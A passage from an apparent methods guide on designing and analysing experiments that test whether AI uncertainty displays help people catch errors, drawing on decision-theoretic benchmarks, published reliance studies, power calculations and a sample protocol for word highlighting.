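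The time per check matters just as much, and a display helps most when that time is moderate. If the interface put the relevant source beside each answer and cut a check to 15 seconds, users could check everything in 1,500 seconds and get every answer right, which is faster than using an oracle display with 60-second checks. If a check took ten minutes, finding an error among the flagged answers would take 1,190 extra seconds, while missing it would lose users only 300, so they would do best to accept everything.

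Real checks also miss errors. If checking an answer caught an error only 80% of the time, checking the flagged answers would make 92% of all answers correct, and checking everything would make 96% correct. A pilot study that measures how long checks take and how often they succeed will therefore improve the estimate more than refining the arithmetic.

Software could also use the signal without showing it to anyone, by accepting the 70 unflagged answers automatically and sending only the other 30 to a person. This would also give 95%, in 1,800 seconds instead of 2,150. A display does better than this system only if users catch some of the errors among the unflagged answers. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) compared such policies for fact-checking. The best policy automated the cases in which the AI was confident and left the uncertain ones to people, who could see the AI's prediction.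 Showing them the prediction added negligible benefit over selective automation alone.

### When users cannot check

Many users have no source to consult and can only replace a doubtful answer with their own. Suppose they are right 65% of the time unaided. If they replace the 30 flagged answers, they get 19.5 of those right on average. The unflagged answers include another 65 correct ones, so accuracy reaches 84.5%, only 4.5 points above accepting everything. Even an oracle display would raise it to 93%, because users would correct 13 of the 20 wrong answers.

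The gain is small because replacing answers also discards correct ones. The AI was right on 15 of the 30 flagged answers, and users are right on 19.5. A slightly worse display would turn the gain into a loss. If only 10 of the 30 flagged answers were wrong, the AI would have been right on 20 of them, and users who replaced all 30 would be right on 79.5% of answers overall. Users would do better to ignore those flags, even though the flags would still find errors more often than random ones.

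The calculation also assumes that users are right on 65% of the flagged questions in particular. Questions that are hard for an AI may be hard for people too. If users were right on only half of the flagged questions, the display would add nothing.

### As models make fewer errors

Now suppose a better model makes 4 errors in 100 answers, and the display flags 10 answers, including 3 of the errors, so it still catches three-quarters of them. Accepting every answer takes 500 seconds and gives 96% correct. Checking the flagged answers and accepting the rest takes 1,050 seconds and gives 99% correct. The largest gain in accuracy from these flags has fallen from 15 points to 3, which is much harder to detect in an experiment of the same size.

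Users who cannot check the flagged answers should now keep them. The AI is right on seven of the ten, while users would get 6.5 right on average, so replacing the AI's answers with their own would lower overall accuracy from 96% to 95.5%.

But the display's value does not fall steadily as the model improves. The table gives the total saving per 100 answers, in working time and losses from uncaught errors, compared with the best a user could do without the flags.

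| Cost of an uncaught error | Saving with 20 errors | Saving with 4 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| 300 s | 2,350 s | 350 s |
| 1,000 s | 0 s | 2,450 s |
| 3,600 s | 0 s | 1,350 s |

When errors do little harm, users of the better model can accept almost every answer, and the flags help little. When an error wastes an hour, users of the weaker model have to check every answer. The better model leaves only one error among the 90 unflagged answers, so its users can reasonably leave those unchecked. With the better model, a display could therefore help less with accuracy in everyday tasks and more with saving time in careful work. These savings assume that the flags still catch three-quarters of the errors, which researchers need to retest for each new model.

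### Baseline, benchmark and observed behaviour

The saving in these examples is what decision theorists call the value of information. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, set out a general way to calculate it for experiments with charts, and the method applies equally to uncertainty displays. It has three ingredients:

- the prior, which is the probability of each possible state of the world before anyone looks at the display (here, a 20% chance that an answer is wrong);
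- the signal, which is what the display shows and how it relates to the truth (a flagged answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, an unflagged one about 7%);
- the payoff, which is a score for each combination of action and outcome (here, minus the seconds spent and minus 300 for each uncaught error).

Wu and colleagues then imagine a rational agent who knows all three and always chooses the action with the best expected payoff. The agent's payoff without the signal is the rational baseline, and the payoff with it is the rational benchmark:

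value of information = rational benchmark − rational baseline

In the example with 20 errors, the rational baseline is −6,000, which comes from checking everything, and the benchmark is −3,650. The rational baseline is calculated, so it is not the same as the results of people in the baseline condition.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with someone who must decide whether to salt a car park before a cold night. Salting loses 10 points if it does not freeze, and not salting loses 100 if it does. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its standard deviation is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees with equal probability, so the chance of freezing is about 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%. Without a forecast, the agent knows only the average chance of 8%, never salts and loses 7.96 points on average. An agent who sees the uncertainty salts in the two riskier cases and loses 5.69 on average, so the value of information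 is 2.27 points.

A display that gives only the forecast of 5°C has no value here, because it looks the same every night. The calculation also shows that the payment gives participants little reason to study a display. If they receive $1 per decision plus one cent per point, someone who reads it perfectly earns 94.3 cents and someone who never looks at it earns 92, a difference of 2.3 cents.

High scores can be misleading even in well-regarded experiments. Fernandes and colleagues (2018) asked people to decide when to leave for a bus, using different displays of its predicted arrival time. With the best-known design, a plot of 50 dots, about 80% of decisions earned more than 90% of the best possible payoff. Wu and colleagues calculated that an agent who ignored the display and left at the same well-chosen time in every trial would earn 92%, 90% and 96% of the best possible payoff in the three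 scenarios. A score of 90% is therefore weak evidence that the display helped.

#### Locating the loss

After the experiment, researchers can calculate how far the observed payoff lies between the baseline and the benchmark. Suppose participants in the 100-answer task check 24 of the flagged answers and find 12 errors, then check 14 of the others and find one. They spend 2,590 seconds and miss seven errors, for a payoff of −4,690. That is 1,310 better than the rational baseline, or 56% of the possible improvement of 2,350.

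In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) study people who choose between their own answer and an AI's. Their baseline is the payoff from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is higher. Their benchmark is the payoff of a rational agent who chooses case by case. They divide the gap between the benchmark and the participants' payoff into two losses. To do this, they define reliance as the probability that someone follows the AI when the two answers differ, and calculate the best payoff possible at the participants' level of reliance. The benchmark minus this payoff is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The rest of the gap is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

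The loss from checking can be divided in the same way. Participants made 38 checks, eight more than the rational agent. If they had used those 38 checks as well as possible, on all 30 flagged answers and eight others, their payoff would have been about −3,919. They lost about 269 points by checking too much and 771 by checking the wrong answers. A message urging people to check less would address only about a quarter of the loss, so they mainly need help following the flags.

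Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) that used questions from a law school admission test. The original study found that people assisted by the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, and suggested that overreliance had prevented explanations from adding anything. In the reanalysis, participants did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. No explanation could have helped people do much better than the AI alone, and the researchers could have worked this out from people's unaided accuracy before testing any explanations.

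A low score can also mean that people read a display correctly but could not use the information. To detect this, Wu and colleagues calculate how well a rational agent would score using only participants' responses. Suppose people say "30%" whenever the true chance is 60%. Their calibration is poor, but an agent who knew the pattern could treat "30%" as 60% and act on it. In an experiment on charts of predicted sports scores, correcting for such patterns considerably improved the value of participants' stated probabilities. Participants had taken in much of the information but had trouble expressing it, and redesigning the chart might not have fixed that.

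### Overlapping information

The example without checking assumed that people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, examine what happens when people and the AI rely on some of the same evidence. An earlier paper from the same research group, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), divides the benefit of AI assistance into the value of the new information it provides and a penalty for people misusing it.

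One such misuse is correlation neglect, which means counting shared evidence twice. If a radiologist and an AI both rely on the same shadow in an X-ray, the AI's agreement adds little, but the radiologist may take it as independent confirmation. In the model by Kong and colleagues, someone who ignores the overlap combines the evidence like this:

combined evidence = own evidence + trust × AI's evidence

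Trust is 1 when a person gives the AI's evidence its full weight, and overlap is the share of that evidence the person already has. At full trust, a weak AI makes the person less accurate than working alone once the overlap exceeds 50%. At a trust of 0.5, this happens only above 75%, so some distrust protects people who count the shared evidence twice. A strong enough AI is more accurate alone than with a person who adds noise to its answers. With an overlap of 90% and full trust, the pair is more accurate than either alone only if the AI's evidence is between 0.80 and about 1.07 times as informative as the person's.

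In the 100-answer example, people are right 65% of the time and the AI 80%. In this model, the AI's evidence is therefore nearly five times as informative as the person's. With an AI this strong, people who gave it full weight and ignored the overlap between its evidence and their own would do better than the AI alone only if they already had less than about 13% of its evidence.

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an existing dataset in which online workers answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older AI models, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Assistance raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers using GPT-4o reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o reached alone. Workers using Llama-3.1-8b reached 79.5%, which did not differ significantly from the 78.7% that Llama reached alone. Workers gave the AI's evidence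 only about a quarter of the weight that a rational agent would. The estimated overlap was about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning, so double-counting was a smaller problem here than distrust.

The researchers then simulated workers with better-calibrated trust. Whenever a worker and the AI disagreed, a statistical rule chose the answer more likely to be right, using the worker's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy by 2.6 points, to 87.7%, which was still no better than the AI alone. No worker's trust actually changed, so the 2.6-point gain is an estimate of what a good confidence display might achieve with that model. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) incorrectly presents it as the result of a test that adjusted people's trust.

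### What participants need to know

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers should give participants the information a rational agent would need to find the best action. If participants do not know how often the AI is wrong, what a flag means or how the researchers will score their answers, nobody can say which decision was best for them, and the researchers have no grounds for calling the participants' behaviour biased.

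Their main example is an imagined study in which people use an AI's predictions of delays to decide whether to book flights. Participants see "the model's confidence in its prediction", but the researchers don't tell them exactly what this probability refers to or how often flights are late. Participants follow more wrong predictions when the AI's predictions come with explanations, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance. Hullman and colleagues reject that conclusion because participants have no way to work out when following the AI is the better choice.

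They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021 to see how common the problem is. The framework applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven gave participants enough information in every condition, and another three did so in some conditions. At least 14 of the 39 paid a flat rate. In the 100-answer task, a flat rate would let people earn the same money in a twelfth of the time by accepting every answer instead of checking them all. Accepting everything would then be a sensible response to the payment scheme, though researchers might criticise it as overreliance.

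Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show that a display raises accuracy, even if participants know nothing about priors or payoffs. They argue only that, unless participants have this information, the experiment cannot show they used the display badly.

### Objections to the rational standard

Real users rarely know a prior or a payoff. A nurse who consults a chatbot has no figure for how often it is wrong, and no hospital has told her how many minutes it is worth spending to avoid an error. An experiment that supplies these numbers tests someone better informed than the eventual user. Hullman and colleagues reply that leaving the numbers out does not make an experiment realistic, because participants do not have a nurse's goals. They guess what the researchers want, and differences between their guesses look like differences in judgement. Researchers could instead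 study how serious errors are in the real setting, then use the findings to set the payoffs given to participants in an experiment.

This reply is convincing for experiments that judge people's decisions, but it does not show that well-informed participants will behave like uninformed users. Planning often doesn't require knowing exactly how bad an error is. The display in the first example has no value to a rational user if an error is as bad as losing less than 110 seconds or more than 770, and a rough estimate may be enough to tell whether a task falls between those limits.

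Others may doubt that expected payoff is the right standard. Hullman and colleagues use the rational agent as a benchmark, without claiming that people behave rationally, and ask anyone who prefers another standard to justify it equally well. The main alternatives judge reliance by outcomes, as in the four-outcome scheme described earlier, so they need neither priors nor payoffs. They still involve choices. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three of them. Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one counts as "appropriate reliance" in one, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third.

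Outcome measures can also penalise good decisions. In the first example, if each error adds 300 seconds, the strategy with the best expected result is to accept all the unflagged answers, five of which are wrong. By the usual definition, a user who does this overrelies on a quarter of the AI's wrong answers.

The benchmark is harder to calculate for free-text answers from an LLM. Alex Moehring, one of the economists behind the fact-checking study, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that generative AI has no natural benchmark of this kind to compare people's decisions with. Researchers can count how often each of a flag's two states goes with an error, but a paragraph of advice is different every time. Guo and colleagues faced this problem with hotel reviews and exam questions. Treating every text as a separate signal makes the benchmark too high, because the rational agent memorises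 the right answers. Grouping similar texts makes it too low, because the agent loses information. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate both, as upper and lower bounds.

A benchmark can be too low if it omits information that people can see. In the ChatBench simulation with Llama-3.1-8b, the statistical rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the rule having only two numbers for each question, while the workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. Similarly, the 84.5% in the example without checking is the best result for users who go by the flags alone, and people who can spot a bad argument in an unflagged answer may exceed it.

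## Designing the controlled experiment

Once the arithmetic shows that a display could help, researchers can design an experiment to test whether it does. They should first choose which groups to compare, because this determines what they can learn from the results.

### Comparison groups

The simplest experiment compares a group that sees the uncertainty display with a baseline group. Researchers can add a group that works without AI, one with a placebo display and one with an oracle display.

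| Groups compared | Question |
|---|---|
| No AI and baseline | Does the AI output help people at all? |
| Baseline and display | Does adding the display change the results? |
| Placebo and display | Does it matter where the marks are? |
| Baseline and placebo | Do marks change behaviour even when they carry no information? |
| Baseline and oracle | Could a display of this form help if its signal were near perfect? |
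| Display and oracle | How much could a more accurate signal add? |
| No AI and display | Is it better to work with the AI and its display than without either? |

The no-AI group shows how many mistakes people would have made anyway. In *I'm Not Sure, But...*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 online participants medical questions and gave most of the participants answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its answers without any hedging agreed with it 67% of the time. The no-AI group got 35% of the same questions wrong, so the AI accounts for only about 32 of the 67 percentage points that might otherwise be read as overreliance.

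*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) makes this correction by defining overreliance to include only cases where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation and unassisted reviewers judged the same legal requirement correctly.

The baseline and display groups should differ only in the display, which is hard to arrange. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to correct boxes that a model had drawn around objects in street scenes. For one group, the colour of each box showed how unsure the model was of its position. That group also received extra training material and was told to pay special attention to the uncertain boxes, so the experiment tested the colours and the instruction together. Reminding the baseline group just as pointedly to check the position of each box would have helped to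 separate their effects.

The three displays that Villavicencio and colleagues tested differed in how much text each mark covered and in how they estimated and showed uncertainty. The researchers argue that each level of detail needs its own method and form. That is reasonable for choosing between complete designs, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of the level of detail.

#### Placebo displays

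A placebo group is useful because people may work differently when they believe that an AI is helping them. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, had 64 people identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. For half the trials, the researchers told participants that an AI was adapting the task to their stress level, although there was no AI. Participants expected to do better with the supposed AI, even if they had read that it made people's performance worse. They did somewhat better, and the researchers used a drift-diffusion model to attribute this to participants gathering information faster.

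*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) had tested a similar belief with word puzzles. Kloft and colleagues call such experiments placebo studies, because they compare a sham system with no system to learn about expectations. Researchers testing an uncertainty display need a placebo-controlled study, which compares a working system with a sham one to remove the effect of expectations from the result.

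Lai and Tan's hotel review experiment, published as *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), included an early version of this control. One group saw highlights on words that had influenced the AI's prediction, and another saw the same number of highlights on random words. The random highlights also increased people's trust in the predictions, though less than the real ones did. If the experiment had compared the real highlights only with plain text, the whole increase would have seemed to come from the information in the highlights.

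If a placebo display marks words entirely at random, some marks may fall on "the" or "of", and participants will soon stop taking them seriously. Moving each real mark to another word of the same kind, such as from one number to another, is better. A placebo can draw attention away from errors, so a display that outperforms it may be no better than plain text, and the experiment still needs a baseline group that sees plain text. Researchers should tell participants afterwards that some marks were uninformative, especially if the task involved medical claims.

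#### Oracle displays

An oracle display requires someone to find the errors beforehand. Sarti and colleagues asked three professional translators per language, who took no further part in the study, to correct the machine translations. The oracle display marked text as a minor error if two of the three had changed it, and as a major error if all three had. This is a practical substitute for a list of known errors, but translators also change correct wording that they dislike.

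If people do no better with an oracle display, whose signal is always correct, than without one, making the real signal more accurate is unlikely to help. A small pilot can show this before researchers spend months improving the signal. The test makes little sense for questions with two possible answers, because marking one as wrong reveals that the other is right. It works for longer texts, where people still have to find out what is wrong and how to fix it.

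### Assigning participants

In a between-subjects experiment, each participant works in one condition, while in a within-subjects experiment, each works in several. The within-subjects design requires far fewer participants because some people are much faster or more careful than others, and comparing each person with themselves cancels out those differences.

The drawback is carry-over, where what people do in one condition affects how they work in the next. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found such an effect in cancer diagnosis. Participants who had AI help only during training later made errors that were less alike than those of participants who had never had it. Their group scored 41.3 on a measure of how far members shared the same errors, against 47.1 for the group without AI.

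Counterbalancing is the usual precaution. Half of the participants start with the display and half without it, and each question appears equally often in both conditions, though never twice for the same person. This cancels out practice and fatigue effects that are the same in both orders, but not learning that happens in only one. Suppose people learn from the display that the AI often gets numbers wrong. Those who start with the display will keep checking numbers after it disappears, so their baseline results will be too good and the display will seem less useful than it is. A between-subjects design is safer when people might learn something from the tool.

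Kim and colleagues combined the two designs by showing some groups hedges on half of the AI's answers. They could then compare hedged with unhedged answers within a group, and also compare groups. In the group with impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", participants agreed with 71% of hedged answers and 85% of unhedged ones. If the hedges had affected only the answers that carried them, overall agreement would have been about 7 points lower than in the group without hedges, but it was only about 3 points lower. This discrepancy may be due to chance, but hedges on some answers could also make the others seem more certain. Researchers therefore have to compare groups to measure a display's effect on a whole product.

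#### Practice and working speed

All participants should practise with the interface before the main tasks begin. Otherwise, a display may seem slow only because people are still learning to read it. Researchers can also use the practice tasks to measure how fast each person works. This baseline is most useful in small experiments.

Sarti and colleagues' main experiment split twelve translators per language across four conditions, so one very fast translator could have changed a group's average considerably. To give every condition a similar mix, they ranked the translators by speed in a practice task, divided them into faster, average and slower groups, and randomly assigned people from each group to the four conditions. But all the translators saw highlights in the practice task, including those who later worked without them, so their measured speed partly reflected how they reacted to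 highlights. Measuring speed on plain output would avoid this problem.

Researchers can use the same measurement again in the analysis. If practice speed and later speed correlate at 0.7, adjusting for practice speed removes 0.7² = 49% of the variation between people, so the experiment needs only about half as many participants to measure time equally well.

### Choosing the AI output

Most experiments show everyone the same AI answers, generated in advance. Kim and colleagues collected theirs from Microsoft's Copilot search assistant in July 2023 and changed little except the opening words, where they inserted the hedges, so all the groups saw the same medical information. If participants use a live system, one group may do better because it happened to receive better answers.

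Live output lets people ask follow-up questions, which is a natural way to check a doubtful claim. Researchers who need this should save every answer, have experts judge the answers without knowing each participant's group, and recruit more people to offset the extra variation. Fixed answers also go out of date because a newer model may make fewer and different mistakes, so a display that worked on the old answers needs another test.

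Researchers should choose errors at random from those that the model makes on realistic tasks. If they pick the most striking ones, participants will find them too easily. A small sample of errors can also make a display look better or worse than it is by chance. If a signal catches half of all errors and a test contains four errors, the display will mark at least three of them in 31% of such tests and at most one in another 31%. Researchers should therefore report how well the signal separated right from wrong answers on the questions they used.

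#### The share of wrong answers

In Kim and colleagues' study, the AI answered four of the eight questions wrong, the same proportion as in Villavicencio and colleagues' study. This gives researchers plenty of data on how people react to errors. But few people would keep using a system that is wrong half the time, and overall accuracy in such a test overstates the benefit of a warning in normal use.

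A warning usually makes people reject more answers, including some that are right:

change in accuracy = share of wrong answers × gain on wrong answers − share of right answers × loss on right answers

A display can improve accuracy by helping people reject wrong answers, or reduce it by leading them to reject right ones. These effects have equal weight when half of the answers are wrong, but the loss has nine times the weight of the gain when one in ten is wrong. Even a display that never leads people to reject a right answer will improve accuracy only a fifth as much with 10% errors as with 50%.

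The results from Kim and colleagues illustrate this because they separate the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. When the AI was right, adding a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but...") to its answer lowered participants' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. When the AI was wrong, the hedge raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. The table uses these figures to show the hedge's effect at other AI error rates. It also shows how the difference in accuracy between people who saw unhedged AI answers and people without AI changes with the error rate.

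| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Effect of the hedge | Effect of AI access |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.7 points | −10.6 points |
| 25% | −0.2 points | 0.0 points |
| 10% | −1.9 points | +6.4 points |

In the test with 50% errors, the hedge looks useful and the AI looks harmful. Both conclusions reverse when the error rate is 10%. The researchers had placed the hedges on right and wrong answers alike, so the hedges carried no information about errors. Warnings placed mainly on wrong answers would do better. But when half the answers are wrong, even an uninformative warning can raise accuracy by making people suspicious. A test with that many errors is also biased against displays that reassure people, as the word shading seems to have done.

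These calculations assume that people would react the same way if errors were rarer, which is unlikely. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and raise more false alarms when targets are common. In one experiment, people missed more than half of the targets when 10% of items were targets. People in a test where half the AI's answers are wrong are probably more alert than real users, with or without a display. A display might therefore help real users more than the reweighted figures suggest, by drawing their attention to errors they don't expect.

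A realistic share of errors avoids this problem but requires longer sessions, since eight questions with a 10% error rate would contain fewer than one wrong answer on average. A share of 20% to 30% is a workable compromise if researchers report results separately for right and wrong AI answers. The realistic share also depends on how the system will be used. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them (62%). That error rate is appropriate for studying a system that sends people only the doubtful cases.

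### Sources, payment and participants

Participants should have the same access to search and sources as the eventual users. The no-AI group will then be using search engines, so its accuracy will reflect search as well as people's own knowledge. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants without AI reported searching the internet for 93% of questions, compared with 19% for those with unhedged AI answers. Many search engines now put an AI-written summary above the links, so researchers who want a true no-AI group have to block these summaries.

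Logging what people open is better than asking them. Participants who saw AI answers in that experiment said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, depending on the group, but the logs recorded clicks on those links for only 31% to 35%.

Payment affects how people divide their effort between speed and accuracy. Kim and colleagues paid everyone $5, so participants who hurried earned more per hour. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues paid £2.50 plus a bonus of up to £1 for accuracy. The bonus discourages careless work but gives people no reason to save time beyond wanting to finish. If speed and accuracy both matter, the payment should reflect the real consequences of delays and errors. For example, if an error would waste ten minutes of a colleague's time, it should reduce a participant's pay by as much as working ten minutes longer would. *Underspecified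 Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) warns that people may not understand a payment scheme even if it rewards the right behaviour in theory. Participants should therefore answer questions about the scheme and see their earnings during practice.

Researchers also have to choose between novices and professionals. Novices recruited online are easier to find in the numbers needed to detect small effects, but they may not know enough to act on a mark. Professionals know what to check and how much an error matters, but they are expensive and often differ widely in how they work. Tests with novices can rule out designs that nobody can read, but the final test of a product for professionals needs professionals.

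### Planning the analysis

Researchers should preregister the experiment, which means publishing the hypotheses, exclusions and analysis plan before collecting data. Without a plan, they can try several analyses and report the one that worked, perhaps without noticing. Preregistration still allows changes. Kim and colleagues, for example, disclosed one small departure from their plan and labelled their analysis of overreliance as exploratory.

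The plan should name one or two primary outcomes. Kim and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, from accuracy to how human the system seemed. With 13 independent outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, a display that has no effect still has a 49% chance of producing at least one significant result. One remedy is Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, then the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. Testing stops when a p-value exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first would count as significant, because 0.03 exceeds 0.05 ÷ 2 and testing stops there.

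#### One-tailed tests

A one-tailed test looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value if the result goes that way. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues reported that their display saved time, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.045. A two-tailed version of the same test would give about 0.09, and their two-tailed mixed-effects model gave 0.086. The evidence that the display saved time across all images is therefore weak.

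One-tailed tests are appropriate if an effect in the other direction would not change the conclusion. That is rarely true of uncertainty displays, since a warning may well slow people down and a product team would want to know. Non-inferiority tests are an exception, because the only question is whether a loss exceeds a limit.

#### Exclusions

Online experiments lose many participants to attention checks and other quality controls. Kim and colleagues excluded 252 of 656 people under preregistered rules, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded 83 of 275. Such losses are acceptable if the rules apply equally to all groups.

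It is safest to exclude people before assigning them to groups. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues assigned people first and then excluded anyone who failed a practice test twice. If a display makes the practice test easier, weaker participants will pass more often in the display group, and the groups will no longer be comparable. If researchers must exclude people after assignment, they should report the exclusions for each group and repeat the analysis with everyone included.

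#### Mixed-effects models

Each participant gives several answers, and several participants answer each question. A careful person tends to do well throughout, and a hard question lowers everyone's score. If researchers treat all answers as independent, they will overestimate how much information they have. A mixed-effects model avoids this by estimating how much people and questions vary. For time, a simple version is:

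log of time = effect of the condition + person's usual level + question's usual level + remaining variation

These usual levels are called random intercepts, and they can account for much of the difference in times. When Sarti and colleagues removed translator and text segment from their model of editing times, the share of variation it explained fell from 93% to 41%.

Including questions as a random factor matters because researchers want to draw conclusions about questions that were not in the test. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues included random intercepts for participants but not for images, so their model did not account for some images taking longer than others. Villavicencio and colleagues included both participants and questions. They still assumed that a display has the same effect on every question, because eight answers per person were too few to estimate more complicated patterns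 reliably. The best remedy is a larger pool of questions, with each participant answering only some of them.

### How many people are enough

The experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues shows how sample size limits what researchers can conclude. They had 48 people in each group, and each person answered eight questions, which gives 384 answers per group. In planning the experiment, they assumed an intraclass correlation of 0.20. This means that 20% of the variation in answers comes from differences between people. The design effect measures how much information is lost because answers from the same person resemble each other:

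design effect = 1 + (answers per person − 1) × intraclass correlation = 1 + 7 × 0.20 = 2.4

The 384 answers therefore carry as much information as 384 ÷ 2.4 = 160 independent ones. Baseline accuracy was 65.7%, so the standard error of the difference between two groups is:

√(2 × 0.657 × 0.343 ÷ 160) = 0.053, or 5.3 percentage points

A two-tailed test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. The smallest difference this experiment could reliably detect is therefore about 15 percentage points.

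This rough calculation leaves out the details of the mixed-effects model, but it agrees with the researchers' own planning. They looked for an effect that would double the odds of a correct answer, raising accuracy from 65.7% to 79.3%. Few displays are likely to have an effect that large.

Accuracy with the word shading was 0.9 points lower than in the baseline condition. By the rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to +10 points. This rules out a very large benefit, but is consistent with no effect or with a gain or loss that would matter a great deal in practice. If the shading raised accuracy by five points, an experiment of this size would detect the gain only about one time in six.

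The assumed correlation may be too high for accuracy in this test, because when half of the AI's answers are wrong, people who agree with it at very different rates can get the same score. If there were no correlation, the smallest detectable difference would be just under ten points, which is still large.

Detecting a five-point difference under the original assumptions would take about 420 people per group. Asking each person more questions would help less than recruiting more people. Eight answers from one person are worth 3.3 independent ones, sixteen are worth 4, and no number of answers is worth more than 5. A within-subjects design would be more efficient. If the 96 people in two groups had each answered four questions with the display and four without, the detectable difference would have been about nine points, assuming no carry-over and a similar effect on everyone.

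### A protocol for testing word highlighting

Suppose a company offers an AI research assistant that answers questions about biomedical papers with a short paragraph that links to its sources. The company wants to know whether highlighting doubtful words helps readers correct false claims without slowing them down much. The figures below are assumptions that a pilot study should check.

#### Groups and participants

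A pilot compares 30 people using an oracle display with 30 in the baseline condition. If people correct 40% of wrong answers in the baseline condition and 90% with the oracle display, a pilot of this size has a better than 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the pilot shows no sign of a gain, the company should work on the sources or the interface before improving the signal.

The main experiment has 140 people in each of three groups: baseline, display and placebo. There is no group without AI, because the company already offers the assistant and is only deciding whether to add highlights. Participants have a degree in the life sciences and read research papers regularly. The company recruits about 600 people, expecting to lose 30% in screening and practice.

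Everyone first checks three practice answers without highlights. Those who finish and pass a short test on the instructions enter the experiment. Because people arrive one at a time, the researchers use speed limits from the pilot to sort them into fast, average and slow workers, then randomly assign people within each category to the three groups.

#### Tasks and payment

Two specialists check a large set of the current model's answers against the papers. The researchers then draw 36 right answers and 12 wrong ones at random. Each participant receives nine of the right answers and three of the wrong ones, in random order. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers report how many of the 12 wrong answers have a highlight on the false claim.

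Participants can open the linked papers and search a database of abstracts. They correct or delete any claim they think is false, then estimate the probability, from 0% to 100%, that their final answer contains no false claim. The interface records the time from when the answer appears until they submit.

On top of a base payment, participants earn 50 cents for each correct final answer and lose one cent for every ten seconds they spend, so a mistake costs them the same amount as 500 seconds of work. All groups learn that about one answer in four contains an error. Both groups with highlights also learn that the experiment uses several kinds of highlighting, some more accurate than others. This is true for everyone and doesn't reveal who has the placebo. However, participants would need to know more to use the highlights as well as possible, so the experiment may understate what the display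 could do with full instructions.

#### Outcomes and margins

The primary outcomes are the share of final answers without a false claim and the time per answer, which may rise by no more than 10%. Two graders who do not know the participant's group judge every edit. The researchers expect 83% of answers in the baseline condition to have no false claim and want to detect a gain of six percentage points, which requires about 140 people per group if the intraclass correlation is 0.20.

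The researchers carry out three tests in a fixed order:

| Test | Passes if |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, display against baseline | accuracy is higher with the display, two-tailed p below 0.05 |
| Time, display against baseline | the whole 95% confidence interval is below a 10% increase |
| Accuracy, display against placebo | accuracy is higher with the display, two-tailed p below 0.05 |

The researchers stop at the first comparison that is not statistically significant and treat any later ones as exploratory. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5% without a correction for multiple tests. The Brier score and the area under the ROC curve for people's stated confidence are secondary outcomes, as are ratings of how useful the highlights seemed. The researchers use Holm's method to correct for testing several secondary outcomes.

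#### Analysis

The researchers preregister two mixed-effects models, a logistic one for accuracy and one for the logarithm of time. Both models include each participant's group and practice speed, use random intercepts for participants and AI answers, and allow the effect of the display to vary between answers. After assignment, the researchers exclude participants only for technical failures, and they report these failures for each group.

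Measuring practice speed and adjusting for it makes the time test much more powerful. Suppose people's average log times have a standard deviation of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.7 with their practice times. If the display doesn't change speed, the experiment has about an 80% chance of passing the time test with the adjustment and about a 50% chance without it.

If the display passes the first two tests but not the third, the company has no good evidence that the position of the highlights matters. It should then try a cheaper alternative, such as a simple reminder to check the answer. If the display fails the first test with an observed difference of zero, the confidence interval will run from about −4 to +4 points, which would rule out the six-point gain but not a smaller one.

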